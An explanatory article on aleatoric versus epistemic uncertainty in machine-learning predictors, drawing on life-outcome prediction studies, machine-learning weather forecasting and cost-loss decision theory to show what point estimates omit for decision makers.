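# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in learned predictors, and what point estimates omit for decision makers

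## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes among cases with identical inputs, which remains however good the model is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as the true relation between inputs and outcomes. The words mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge" (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*), and engineers usually write "aleatory" for "aleatoric". People draw the distinction partly to decide what to do about a doubtful prediction. If a hospital's risk model does badly on a rare disease because its records include few such patients, more records should help. More records of the same kind will not help if patients with identical records go on to fare differently.

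### Predictors and their outputs

A predictor is a rule that takes facts about a case, called the inputs x, and returns a forecast of something still unknown, called the outcome y. For a weather model, x might be today's pressure and temperature readings and y tomorrow's rainfall. For a clinical model, x is a patient's record and y is whether the patient develops sepsis. In a learned predictor, an algorithm picks the rule by fitting it to training cases, for which both x and y are known. Capital X and Y stand for the inputs and outcome of a case drawn at random from the population.

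Inputs rarely determine the outcome. Among all patients with the same temperature, pulse and blood count, some develop sepsis and some do not. The true conditional distribution p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", gives the share of each possible outcome among cases with inputs x. Nobody observes it directly. In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty about the next y that would remain even for a person who knew p(y|x) perfectly.

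A model can return a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, or a point estimate, which is a single value or label ("2 mm of rain", "no sepsis") with no indication of how far off it may be. The best single value depends on the penalty for error. If the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the best value is E[Y|X], the average outcome among cases with those inputs. A predictive distribution can also be wrong. It is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Forecasters can check calibration only over many cases.

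### A die of unknown bias

Suppose a die is loaded to land on six with probability 0.3, and an observer who does not know this wants to predict whether the next roll will be a six. At the start she has epistemic uncertainty, because she does not know the bias, and aleatoric uncertainty, because even if she knew the bias she would not know the next roll.

As she rolls the die more, her epistemic uncertainty about its bias shrinks towards zero. If she uses the share of sixes so far as her estimate, its typical error is about 0.046 after 100 rolls and about 0.0046 after 10,000. The next roll remains just as random, with a 0.3 probability of a six, and no record of past rolls, however long, will let her predict it with certainty.

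Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a coin and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

A probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. If one observer is sure that a coin is fair and another considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, both give heads a probability of 1/2, because the average over all the possible biases is also 1/2. Their predictions differ only after they see evidence. After ten heads in a row, the first observer still gives heads a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 11/12.

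### How squared error splits in two

The die is a case of a general result about prediction error. Let f be the trained model, so that f(X) is its point estimate for a new case. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The left side is the average squared prediction error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call the first term on the right irreducible error and the second learning error. Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes among cases with the same inputs, averaged over all inputs. It does not depend on f, so a better algorithm cannot reduce it. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's estimate and the true average outcome for those inputs.

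The proof takes a few lines. Write the miss as a sum of two gaps:

Y − f(X) = (Y − E[Y|X]) + (E[Y|X] − f(X))

Squaring the sum gives the square of each gap plus twice their product. Among new cases with the same inputs, E[Y|X] − f(X) is fixed, and Y − E[Y|X] averages to zero because deviations above and below an average cancel. The product therefore averages to zero, leaving only the squares.

Score a six on the die as 1 and anything else as 0. The irreducible squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the observer estimates the probability of a six as the share of sixes in n rolls, the learning error adds 0.21/n on average. The total is 0.2121 after 100 rolls and 0.21002 after 10,000. By the hundredth roll, the observer's predictions are almost as good as they can get, but they are still poor.

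Irreducible error is aleatoric uncertainty measured in squared error. Learning error corresponds less closely to epistemic uncertainty, because learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the true average, while epistemic uncertainty is how unsure a person should be about that error. A prediction can be far from the true average without anything in the model's output indicating it.

### More cases and more inputs

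"More data" can mean more cases, more inputs per case, or both, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that these affect different terms of the sum. More cases reduce learning error, but may not eliminate it, and leave irreducible error unchanged. For example, someone who fits a straight line to a curved relation using endless cases will find the best straight line but still miss the curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt about the right type of model "model uncertainty" and doubt from estimating that model with limited data "approximation uncertainty". Both are epistemic, but only approximation uncertainty is sure to fade as cases of the same kind accumulate.

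Adding inputs can lower irreducible error, but it tends to raise learning error. In the die example, suppose the person rolling has in fact been using two dice, choosing between them at random before each roll. The red one lands on six half the time, and the white one does so one time in ten. An observer who sees only the results still sees a six with probability 0.3, and the variance is still 0.21. If she also sees the colour, the variance is 0.25 for red and 0.09 for white, or 0.17 on average. The difference of 0.04 was noise to her before, and she can now predict it from the colour. But she has two biases to learn, each from about half of the rolls, so after 100 rolls her learning error is about 0.0034, up from 0.0021. Here the drop in irreducible error clearly outweighs the rise in learning error, but with thousands of inputs and few cases it may not.

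Lundberg and colleagues studied a task of that sort. Hundreds of researchers had used a long-running survey of American families to predict children's school grades at age 15. They had 12,942 survey answers per child, collected between birth and age 9, and 2,121 children as training cases. The best model's squared error was only 19% lower than the error from guessing the training average for every child. Even if every answer were yes or no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so it would be impossible to find a group of identical children for each combination and average their grades.

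To find out what the model had missed, the team interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the prediction. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 on a four-point scale but reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. This happened after age 9, so the inputs, which were collected by then, could not have recorded it. Lola reported 3.75, better than her predicted 3.04. In her early years, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which a survey could have asked about. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so it put her in the same category as children with far milder troubles at home.

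The stories describe three sources of irreducible error: an event after the inputs were collected, an input that nobody measured, and an input measured too coarsely. The interviews are good evidence that such sources exist, but we can't infer from them how much error each one causes or how the total divides between irreducible error and learning error. This is because people can find a plausible reason for a bad school year after the fact, and the study did not estimate the two kinds of error separately.

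### "Irreducible" depends on the inputs

As the red and white dice show, aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of objects that overlap when plotted along a single feature. In the overlap, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, so the aleatoric uncertainty disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute notions, and that changing the inputs, the outcomes or the class of models can turn one into the other.

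In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of outcomes at given inputs, and count all other uncertainty as epistemic. Under this definition, the uncertainty about a fair die roll is wholly aleatoric when there are no inputs. If someone could measure the die's starting position and every movement and use them as inputs, mechanics would determine the roll and its variance would be zero.

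In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) leave the classification to the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. They wrote that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* discusses an example from earthquake forecasting. One analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events in time and place. Another can model individual faults, whose number, position and state of stress are largely unknown. Both have the same knowledge of the ground and arrive at about the same average hazard for a building site, but much more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the model with faults.

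The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still meaningful. Once the inputs, outcome and population are fixed, E[Var(Y|X)] is a definite number, even if it is hard to estimate. But we can't infer from it how predictable the outcome would be to someone with different information.

### Where the terms came from

The two ideas are about as old as the mathematics of probability, which took shape around 1660. In a 1975 history of the subject, the philosopher Ian Hacking called probability "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* explains that people use the word both for real unpredictability, as before the throw of a die, and for their own lack of knowledge about something that may already be settled. Gruber and colleagues see this as an early form of the disagreement between frequentist statisticians, who define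 probability as a long-run frequency, and Bayesians, who define it as a degree of belief.

The words entered technical use through engineers who assess the risk of rare failures. The journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published a special issue on aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in 1996 and returned to epistemic uncertainty in 2004. Stephen Hora argued in 1996 that the two kinds of uncertainty often could not be cleanly separated. Engineers still use both terms. The wind on a building is random, but engineers model it from a limited record of past weather, so models of aleatory uncertainty are themselves "inherently epistemic" (*Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*).

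Machine-learning researchers had begun to borrow the terms by the early 2010s, and Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) did much to make them standard. Citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they described aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away. They trained a neural network to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, using a quarter, a half and then all of a set of 400 images. The network's epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while its aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. These figures are the network's own estimates of its uncertainty. They change as the definitions lead one to expect, but that does not show they are correct. Bickford Smith and colleagues dispute whether the two terms hold up at all in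 machine learning, because Kendall and Gal, and many after them, use each term for several different quantities.

Like "irreducible", the phrase "enough data" needs a qualification, because more data of the wrong kind may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple example. Suppose a hidden switch is on or off with equal chance, and the input x is 0 or 1. When x = 0, each outcome is a fair coin flip independent of the switch, and when x = 1, the outcome shows the switch's position. If all the training cases come from x = 0, a model predicting the outcome at x = 1 faces even odds, however many cases it has seen. The uncertainty is epistemic because knowing the switch's position would remove it, and a single observation at x = 1 reveals that position.

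Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data a person can collect, as well as how much. The example is artificial, and the barrier is weaker if even a few training cases come from x = 1. If only one case in a hundred does, though, it still takes on the order of a hundred cases to learn much. A lender faces a similar problem when it wants to predict repayment among the kinds of applicants it has always turned down, and its existing loan book may not help much, however large it is.

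## What does a single prediction leave out?

When a model gives a lender or a doctor a single number, that number summarizes a predictive distribution. The type of summary depends on the loss, which is the penalty for error that training tries to minimize on average. Squared error and absolute error, the two most common losses for numerical outcomes, lead to different summaries.

### Which summary the loss selects

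Squared error leads to the mean. For any single prediction c, the algebra that split prediction error into two terms gives

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c is the mean. Absolute error, the distance between c and the outcome, is smallest on average when c is the median, the value with half the outcomes on either side. Raising c by a millimetre adds a millimetre of error for every outcome below c and removes a millimetre for every outcome above it, so it reduces the average error as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above c. Both results hold separately at each value of the inputs. A classifier scored by its share of wrong labels does best by predicting the most probable label.

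Suppose a storm has a 40% chance of hitting a town and dropping 40 mm of rain, and otherwise leaves it dry. The mean is 16 mm, an amount that never falls, and the median is 0 mm. If the chance of a hit rises from 49% to 51%, the mean moves from 19.6 to 20.4 mm, while the median jumps from 0 to 40 mm. Real rainfall would vary a little around each of the two amounts, but the mean would still lie in the gap between them, and a reader given only the mean or the median would not know that there were two likely outcomes.

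The match between loss and summary also matters when people compare forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three imaginary forecasters. A statistician who knew how the data arose forecast the true conditional mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. Most values were small and a few were very large, so the median was less than half the mean, and the statistician was reporting the wrong summary for absolute error. Forecasting the median instead lowered her absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either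 name the score in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean.

Yes/no outcomes are an exception, because their mean determines the whole predictive distribution. If sepsis is coded as 1 and no sepsis as 0, the mean is the probability of sepsis. A model that minimises squared error on such outcomes therefore omits none of the aleatoric uncertainty unless someone converts its probability into a label. With a 50% cutoff, for example, a patient with a 2% chance of sepsis and one with a 40% chance are both labelled "no sepsis".

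### Why predictions vary less than outcomes

For other outcomes, squared-error training discards the scatter even when data are unlimited. If a second town had the same weather readings but got 16 mm of rain every time, a model with endless records from both towns would forecast 16 mm for each. The scatter in the first town adds the same amount to the loss whatever the model predicts, so training does not push the model to represent it. The developers could measure the average error on new cases, but one average for both towns would not show that only the first is hard to forecast.

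One consequence is that good predictions vary less than the outcomes they predict. The law of total variance makes this exact:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the best possible point predictions, and the second is the irreducible error. With the red and white dice, an observer who sees the colour and knows both biases predicts 0.5 or 0.1. These are the best possible predictions, although every roll scores 0 or 1. Their variance is only 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the rolls.

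Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much narrower the predictions should be. Rescale the outcome to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the predictions have standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcome, the average squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ

which is smallest when s = ρ. A forecaster whose predictions correlate 0.5 with the outcomes should therefore spread them only half as widely as the outcomes. Anyone who uses such predictions to count extreme cases, say by adding up how many patients have a predicted hospital stay of over 30 days, will usually count too few.

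### Blurred weather forecasts

A deterministic weather model returns one future for each starting state of the atmosphere, and most machine-learning models of this kind have learned by minimising squared or absolute error. In their review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain that when several sharp futures are plausible, these losses favour a forecast smoother than any of them. This smoothing is visible on maps.

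Suppose a storm of strength A is equally likely to end up in either of two places. A forecast that puts the full storm in one place is exactly right half the time. The other half, it has a squared error of A² where it missed the storm and another A² where it falsely predicted one, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its total squared error therefore averages A². A forecast of a half-strength storm in both places always has a total squared error of (A/2)² + (A/2)² = A²/2. This second forecast has half the average error, even though it predicts weather that will not happen.

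Position errors are penalized most heavily for small features. A formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) implies that a 50 km error is penalized more than a thousand times as heavily for a thunderstorm system with a wavelength of 200 km as for a wave 8,000 km long. It also implies that misplacing a wave-shaped feature by more than a sixth of its wavelength, about 33 km for the thunderstorm system, is penalized more than leaving it out.

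Subich and colleagues measured the blur in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts on a grid with points at most about 28 km apart. In its five-day forecasts, features with wavelengths of 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy, and shorter ones had lost more. Its five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in 2022 placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. The team then trained the model further with a loss that scores the strength of features separately from their placement. By their measure, the finest scale the model represented realistically improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its cyclones were no longer too weak. Its errors in storm position stayed about the same.

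The retrained model's map looks like real weather, but it shows only one possible future, so a reader cannot tell from it that the storm might come ashore 125 km away. Sharpening a forecast and stating its uncertainty are separate tasks, and other groups do both by training a model to generate many possible futures. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), who built one such model, *FourCastNet 3*, observe that over-smoothed deterministic forecasts are closer to the average of many simulated futures than to any single one.

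Making a prediction sharper reduces its accuracy at each point. Even a future drawn at random from the true predictive distribution has, on average, twice the squared error of the mean. Zhou, Wikner and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems*, found a similar trade-off in simulated fluids and climate. Random sampling recovered fine detail, but they had to average many samples to regain pointwise accuracy. Beucler and colleagues do not consider smoothing necessarily a defect, since it helps keep long forecasts stable and accurate at large scales. Smoothing is more harmful to someone who needs to know the peak wind.

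### Predicting children's grades

The same narrowing occurs in predictions about people, where no map shows it. Lundberg and colleagues' interviews followed up unexplained cases from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict school grades and other outcomes from a survey of American families. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams built models for six outcomes at age 15, including grades, the child's perseverance ("grit") and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld the outcomes of some families and scored every team on them. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model that used essentially four variables chosen by an expert.

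*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018) describes the entry that came first on grades. Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues started with the 12,942 survey variables and dropped those that barely varied or were mostly missing, which left 5,168. They then turned each possible answer to a categorical question into its own yes/no input, bringing the total to almost 25,000. They fitted a linear model and several decision-tree models and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to the models that had scored better in the contest's interim rankings.

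The winner's 19% cut in squared error is an R² of 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the training average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Since 0.81 of the squared error remains, the typical error is the square root of that, or 0.90 of the outcome's standard deviation. The extensive survey data therefore narrowed the spread around the prediction by only 10%.

The typical error fell from about 0.65 to 0.59 grade points on a scale from 1 to 4. Among the interviewed children, Lola's grades were 0.71 above her prediction, or 1.2 typical errors. If errors roughly follow a bell curve, more than one child in five would miss by at least that much. Charles's grades were 1.40 below his prediction, or 2.4 typical errors, and about one child in sixty would miss by at least that much. A reader given only the prediction 3.04 can't tell that 3.75 would be an ordinary result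 and 1.6 a surprising one.

Lundberg and colleagues chose families to interview by sorting children outside the training data by predicted grade and sampling from the bottom, middle and top thirds. They included some children whose grades were close to the prediction, to compare with those whose grades were far from it. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, and so was less tempted to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

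Some of the events after age 9 were lasting and others were brief. Bella had a settled childhood with two employed parents until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles's grades recovered once his mother stopped him attending online school from the basement. The survey also missed some facts, such as that one boy's landlord took an interest in the family and built a gym in their basement. It recorded that Hennessey was "not very close" to her mother, but not that they had physical fights and that Hennessey had been put out of the house. The model predicted a GPA of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

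The missing facts differed from child to child, and each might matter to only a few families. The researchers therefore did not find a short list of questions that would have fixed the predictions.

### Hundreds of other outcomes

Other outcomes in the same survey were also hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions for 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. The team trained up to 15,160 models per outcome, and their results on the Challenge's outcomes were close to those of the winning entries. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the training average.

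The table converts a few of these scores into spreads. The last column is for predictions scaled to minimise squared error, so their spread equals their correlation with the outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² | Typical error (outcome's standard deviation = 1) | Spread of predictions (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 484 outcomes | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| School grades, Challenge winner | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
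| Household income | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Halving the typical error would take an R² of 0.75, which none of the 484 outcomes reached.

Lundberg and colleagues had guessed that outcomes would be more predictable when the same thing had been measured earlier, and height and income fit that guess. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the best of the thousands of models. For the median outcome, the full procedure added only 0.01 to the R² of a model with one input.

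Outcomes that averaged several survey items were somewhat easier to predict, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02 for the rest, perhaps because chance variation in single items partly cancels. Charles's case suggests the same thing, since averaging over several years would have reduced the effect of his one bad term. These results come from one survey and standard methods, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer models pretrained on many other tables of data.

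### How much of the remaining error is chance?

An R² of 0.19 doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.81 is irreducible error and how much is learning error. The winning model could get that score if the survey answers allowed no better prediction of grades, or if they determined grades completely and the model explained only about a fifth of the variance.

The teams' predictions clustered near the average, and different teams tended to miss on the same families. These shared misses could come from too little training data, although the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) treats them as a sign of an intrinsic limit that no change of algorithm would remove. Minimizing squared error pushes predictions toward the average whenever the inputs are weak or the model has learned little from them. The teams also all trained on the same few families, and only 1,165 of the 2,121 training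 children had a recorded grade average. Every team would have missed a pattern too complex to learn from so few children.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar objection. Low scores can show that an outcome is inherently unpredictable only if the methods and data are good enough to approach the best possible model and the researchers measured the right inputs and outcome. The 160 teams covered the available methods well, but the data set was small for its 12,942 inputs. Lundberg and colleagues note that even if an expert cut the inputs to 1,000 and allowed only effects of single inputs and pairs, the model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

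One way to estimate the floor directly is to compare near-identical cases. Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, give the example of two students with the same recorded details who go on to earn $90,000 and $50,000. Any model must predict the same salary for both, so its predictions for the pair are off by at least $20,000 on average. Their method generalises this by giving a hypothetical model every true outcome but requiring it to make similar predictions for similar cases. The smallest error this model can achieve is the estimated floor. In simulations with 3 to 12 inputs, the estimates were usually within about 10% of the true model's performance. The method has no proven guarantee, though, and it would find few similar cases in the Challenge, where hardly any two children are alike across thousands of answers.

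Another way is to collect far more cases and see whether the error keeps falling. In a contest in the Netherlands, 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some trained models on a survey with 987 known outcomes, and others on government registers covering about 4 million people. The organisers scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, with 1 as a perfect score. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey group, which raises F1, but the survey model still scored 0.63 when the rates were matched.

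The register model improved little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and very different kinds of model ended up with similar scores. The main obstacle was therefore probably missing inputs or chance rather than a shortage of cases. Unlike the registers, the survey included people's own plans. A simple model using only whether and when respondents intended to have children scored 0.64 on the original survey group.

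Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much chance alone would limit the predictions. They simulated people whose births depended on age, partnership and intentions, and on luck in the month of conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. A model given age, partnership and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at the survey's sample size, depending on how many births they attributed to contraceptive failure. The best real survey model scored 0.76, so these kinds of luck explain only part of its error.

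The ceiling could be higher or lower than estimated. Genetic or health data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck, which would raise the ceiling. But the simulated people never change their minds about having children or lose a partner or a job, and chance in those parts of life would lower it. No one yet knows how much of the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling better data could close.

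## Why can the missing spread change the right decision?

The error around a prediction matters to a decision when the outcome could differ enough from the prediction that another action would have been better. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century.

Suppose a fruit grower can pay C to fully protect her orchard from tonight's frost. If she does nothing, she loses L if frost comes and nothing otherwise. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs her pL on average, so she should protect the orchard when pL is more than C, or equivalently when p is more than C/L.

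If C is 2,000 and L is 10,000, her threshold is 20%. The forecast low is +1°C. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, the chance of a temperature below zero is 31%. Doing nothing would cost about 3,100 on average, so she should protect. If the standard deviation is 0.5°C, the chance of frost is only 2% and doing nothing would cost about 230 on average, so she should not. Protecting is the better choice only when the standard deviation is above about 1.2°C, so a grower who sees only "+1°C" cannot tell whether to protect.

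### One forecast for many users

On the night with a 31% chance of frost, a neighbour who would have to pay 5,000 to avoid the same loss should do nothing. No single yes/no forecast can lead both growers to the right action. If the forecaster publishes the probability, each grower can compare it with her own threshold for acting.

Relative economic value (REV) measures how much a forecast is worth to a user with a given C/L. It compares the average expense of following the forecast with the average expense under two benchmarks. The first is the better of always protecting and never protecting, which is the best policy for someone who knows only how often the event happens. The second is a perfect forecast.

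REV = (E_fixed − E_forecast) / (E_fixed − E_perfect)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the fixed policy scores 0. Suppose frost comes on one night in ten, and a yes/no forecast predicts 80% of frosts and raises a false alarm on 5% of frost-free nights. The table shows the average expense per night for four growers who each stand to lose 10,000.

| Cost of protecting | C/L | Better fixed policy | Following the forecast | Perfect forecast | REV |
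|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 200 (always protect) | 225 | 20 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 (either) | 325 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 1,000 (never protect) | 450 | 200 | 0.69 |
| 7,000 | 0.70 | 1,000 (never protect) | 1,075 | 700 | −0.25 |

Frost follows 64% of this forecaster's warnings and 2.3% of the all-clears. A grower whose threshold C/L is below 2.3% should protect even after an all-clear, and one whose threshold is above 64% should do nothing even after a warning, so the forecast is useless to both. The forecast is most valuable to a grower whose threshold equals the frequency of frost.

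Real forecasts behave the same way. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* examined five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre's single forecast gave users with a C/L near 0.3 about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but gave no value to users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from its ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions, were worth more to every user and useful to a much wider range of them. Richardson also collected estimates of real ratios: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. People with ratios this low should often act on a small chance of trouble, even though a yes/no forecast would usually be "no" in such cases.

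### How much stock to order

Many decisions involve choosing an amount. A baker pays 1 to make a loaf and sells it for 4, and unsold loaves are worthless. He must decide how many to bake without knowing tomorrow's demand. This is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller deciding how many newspapers to buy.

Each loaf is a small cost-loss decision. Baking the hundredth loaf costs 1, and not baking it loses 4 if at least 100 customers come. He should bake it if the probability of that is more than 1/4. He should therefore keep adding loaves until the chance that demand exceeds his stock has fallen to 1/4, which means baking the 75th percentile of demand. In general, with cost c and price r, the best order q satisfies

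P(demand ≤ q) = (r − c) / r

If demand follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the baker should make about 113 loaves. If the standard deviation is 40, he should make about 127, although the mean is still 100. A baker who sells loaves for only 1.25 should make the 20th percentile of demand, which is 83 loaves when the standard deviation is 20. His average daily profit would be about 15 if he made 100 loaves, compared with 18 if he made 83. The baker who sells at 4 loses a smaller share of his profit by making 100 loaves, about 2%.

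The rule extends the earlier result that the median minimises absolute error. The best value is the median if a unit of excess costs the same as a unit of shortage, and another percentile if the costs differ. Smet (2011) gives forecasts of wind-energy production and electricity demand as examples. Two firms with the same predictive distribution but different costs should therefore plan for different amounts.

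### Jensen's inequality

A more general reason why the average outcome can mislead is that the result of an average input is usually not the average result. Let g(Y) be the cost or payoff when the outcome is Y. Jensen's inequality states that if g is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward,

E[g(Y)] ≥ g(E[Y])

If g curves upward, its graph never falls below the straight line that touches it at the mean of Y. The average of g(Y) is therefore at least the average height of the line, which is g(E[Y]) because the line is straight. If g curves downward, the inequality reverses. For a smooth g and a small spread, the gap is roughly half the second derivative of g at the mean times the variance of Y.

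A wind turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed between the speed at which it starts and the speed at which it reaches full output. If the wind is equally likely to be 4 or 10 metres per second, the average power is about 55% higher than the power at the average speed of 7. Without protection, the grower's loss jumps from zero to 10,000 at a threshold temperature, so her average loss can be higher or lower than her loss at the forecast temperature. At a forecast of +1°C, she would lose nothing if the forecast were exact, but her average loss is 3,100. At a forecast of −1°C with the same spread, she would lose 10,000 if the forecast were exact, but her average loss is 6,900.

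Weather models make this kind of error when they forecast averages. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind vector is zero, and so is the speed computed from it. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found that wind speeds computed from GraphCast's deterministic forecasts were much too low. Their own model, GenCast, generates many possible futures, and when they computed the speed in each one before averaging, almost no bias remained.

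Even a full set of possible futures can omit the quantity a user needs. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) point out that the lowest of several temperature snapshots is never colder than the day's true minimum, and is usually warmer. A frost forecast made from snapshots would therefore underestimate the risk of frost. Their model, GEM-2, forecasts the daily minimum directly.

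### When a point estimate is enough

If the payoff from each action is a linear function of the outcome, a decision maker needs only the mean, because E[a + bY] = a + bE[Y]. For example, a farmer who sells at a fixed price and wants the highest average income can choose between two fields by comparing their mean yields.

This holds only if the grower cares only about average income. Suppose she has savings of 12,000 and values money by its logarithm, a common way to model caution, so that losing most of her savings hurts far more than several small expenses. Her threshold for protecting then falls from 20% to about 10%, so she should protect on a night with a 15% chance of frost.

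A point estimate is also enough if the spread is too small to cross any threshold. If the forecast low is 8°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the probability of frost is about 3 in 100,000, and no realistic error in that probability would change the decision.

In a third case, the spread is the same every night. If the standard deviation is always 2°C, the grower can work out from past forecasts that she should protect whenever the forecast is below about 1.7°C. She needs the temperature in degrees, because she cannot apply her own cutoff to the label "no frost". Forecasters can make the same correction for her by "dressing" a single forecast with the distribution of its past errors. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, report that dressing improves the value of ECMWF's single forecast but that the ensemble is still better several days ahead. NOAA's *Economic Value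 of Weather Forecasts* attributes the advantage of ensembles to their ability to show which days are harder to forecast. The spread is therefore most valuable when it varies from case to case and the decision maker cannot learn it another way.

### A deterministic weather model made probabilistic

Aardvark Weather is a deterministic model that forecasts directly from raw observations by satellites, ships, balloons and ground stations. Its encoder turns the observations into a gridded estimate of the current weather, and its processor moves that estimate forward one day at a time. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) made the model probabilistic in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*. They added learned random noise to the encoder and randomly switched off 5% of the processor's units at each step, then trained the model further on a score that evaluates whole distributions.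 Seven noise draws, each with seven random versions of the processor, gave 49 forecasts at a time.

The team tested the system on 337 start dates in 2018, a year left out of training. For each of six weather variables, they measured how useful the forecasts were for predicting values in the top or bottom tenth for the place and season. Ten days ahead, at the C/L where REV peaks, the ensemble's REV was 0.32 and the original model's was 0.07. One day ahead, the original model was worth using at C/L ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble at ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

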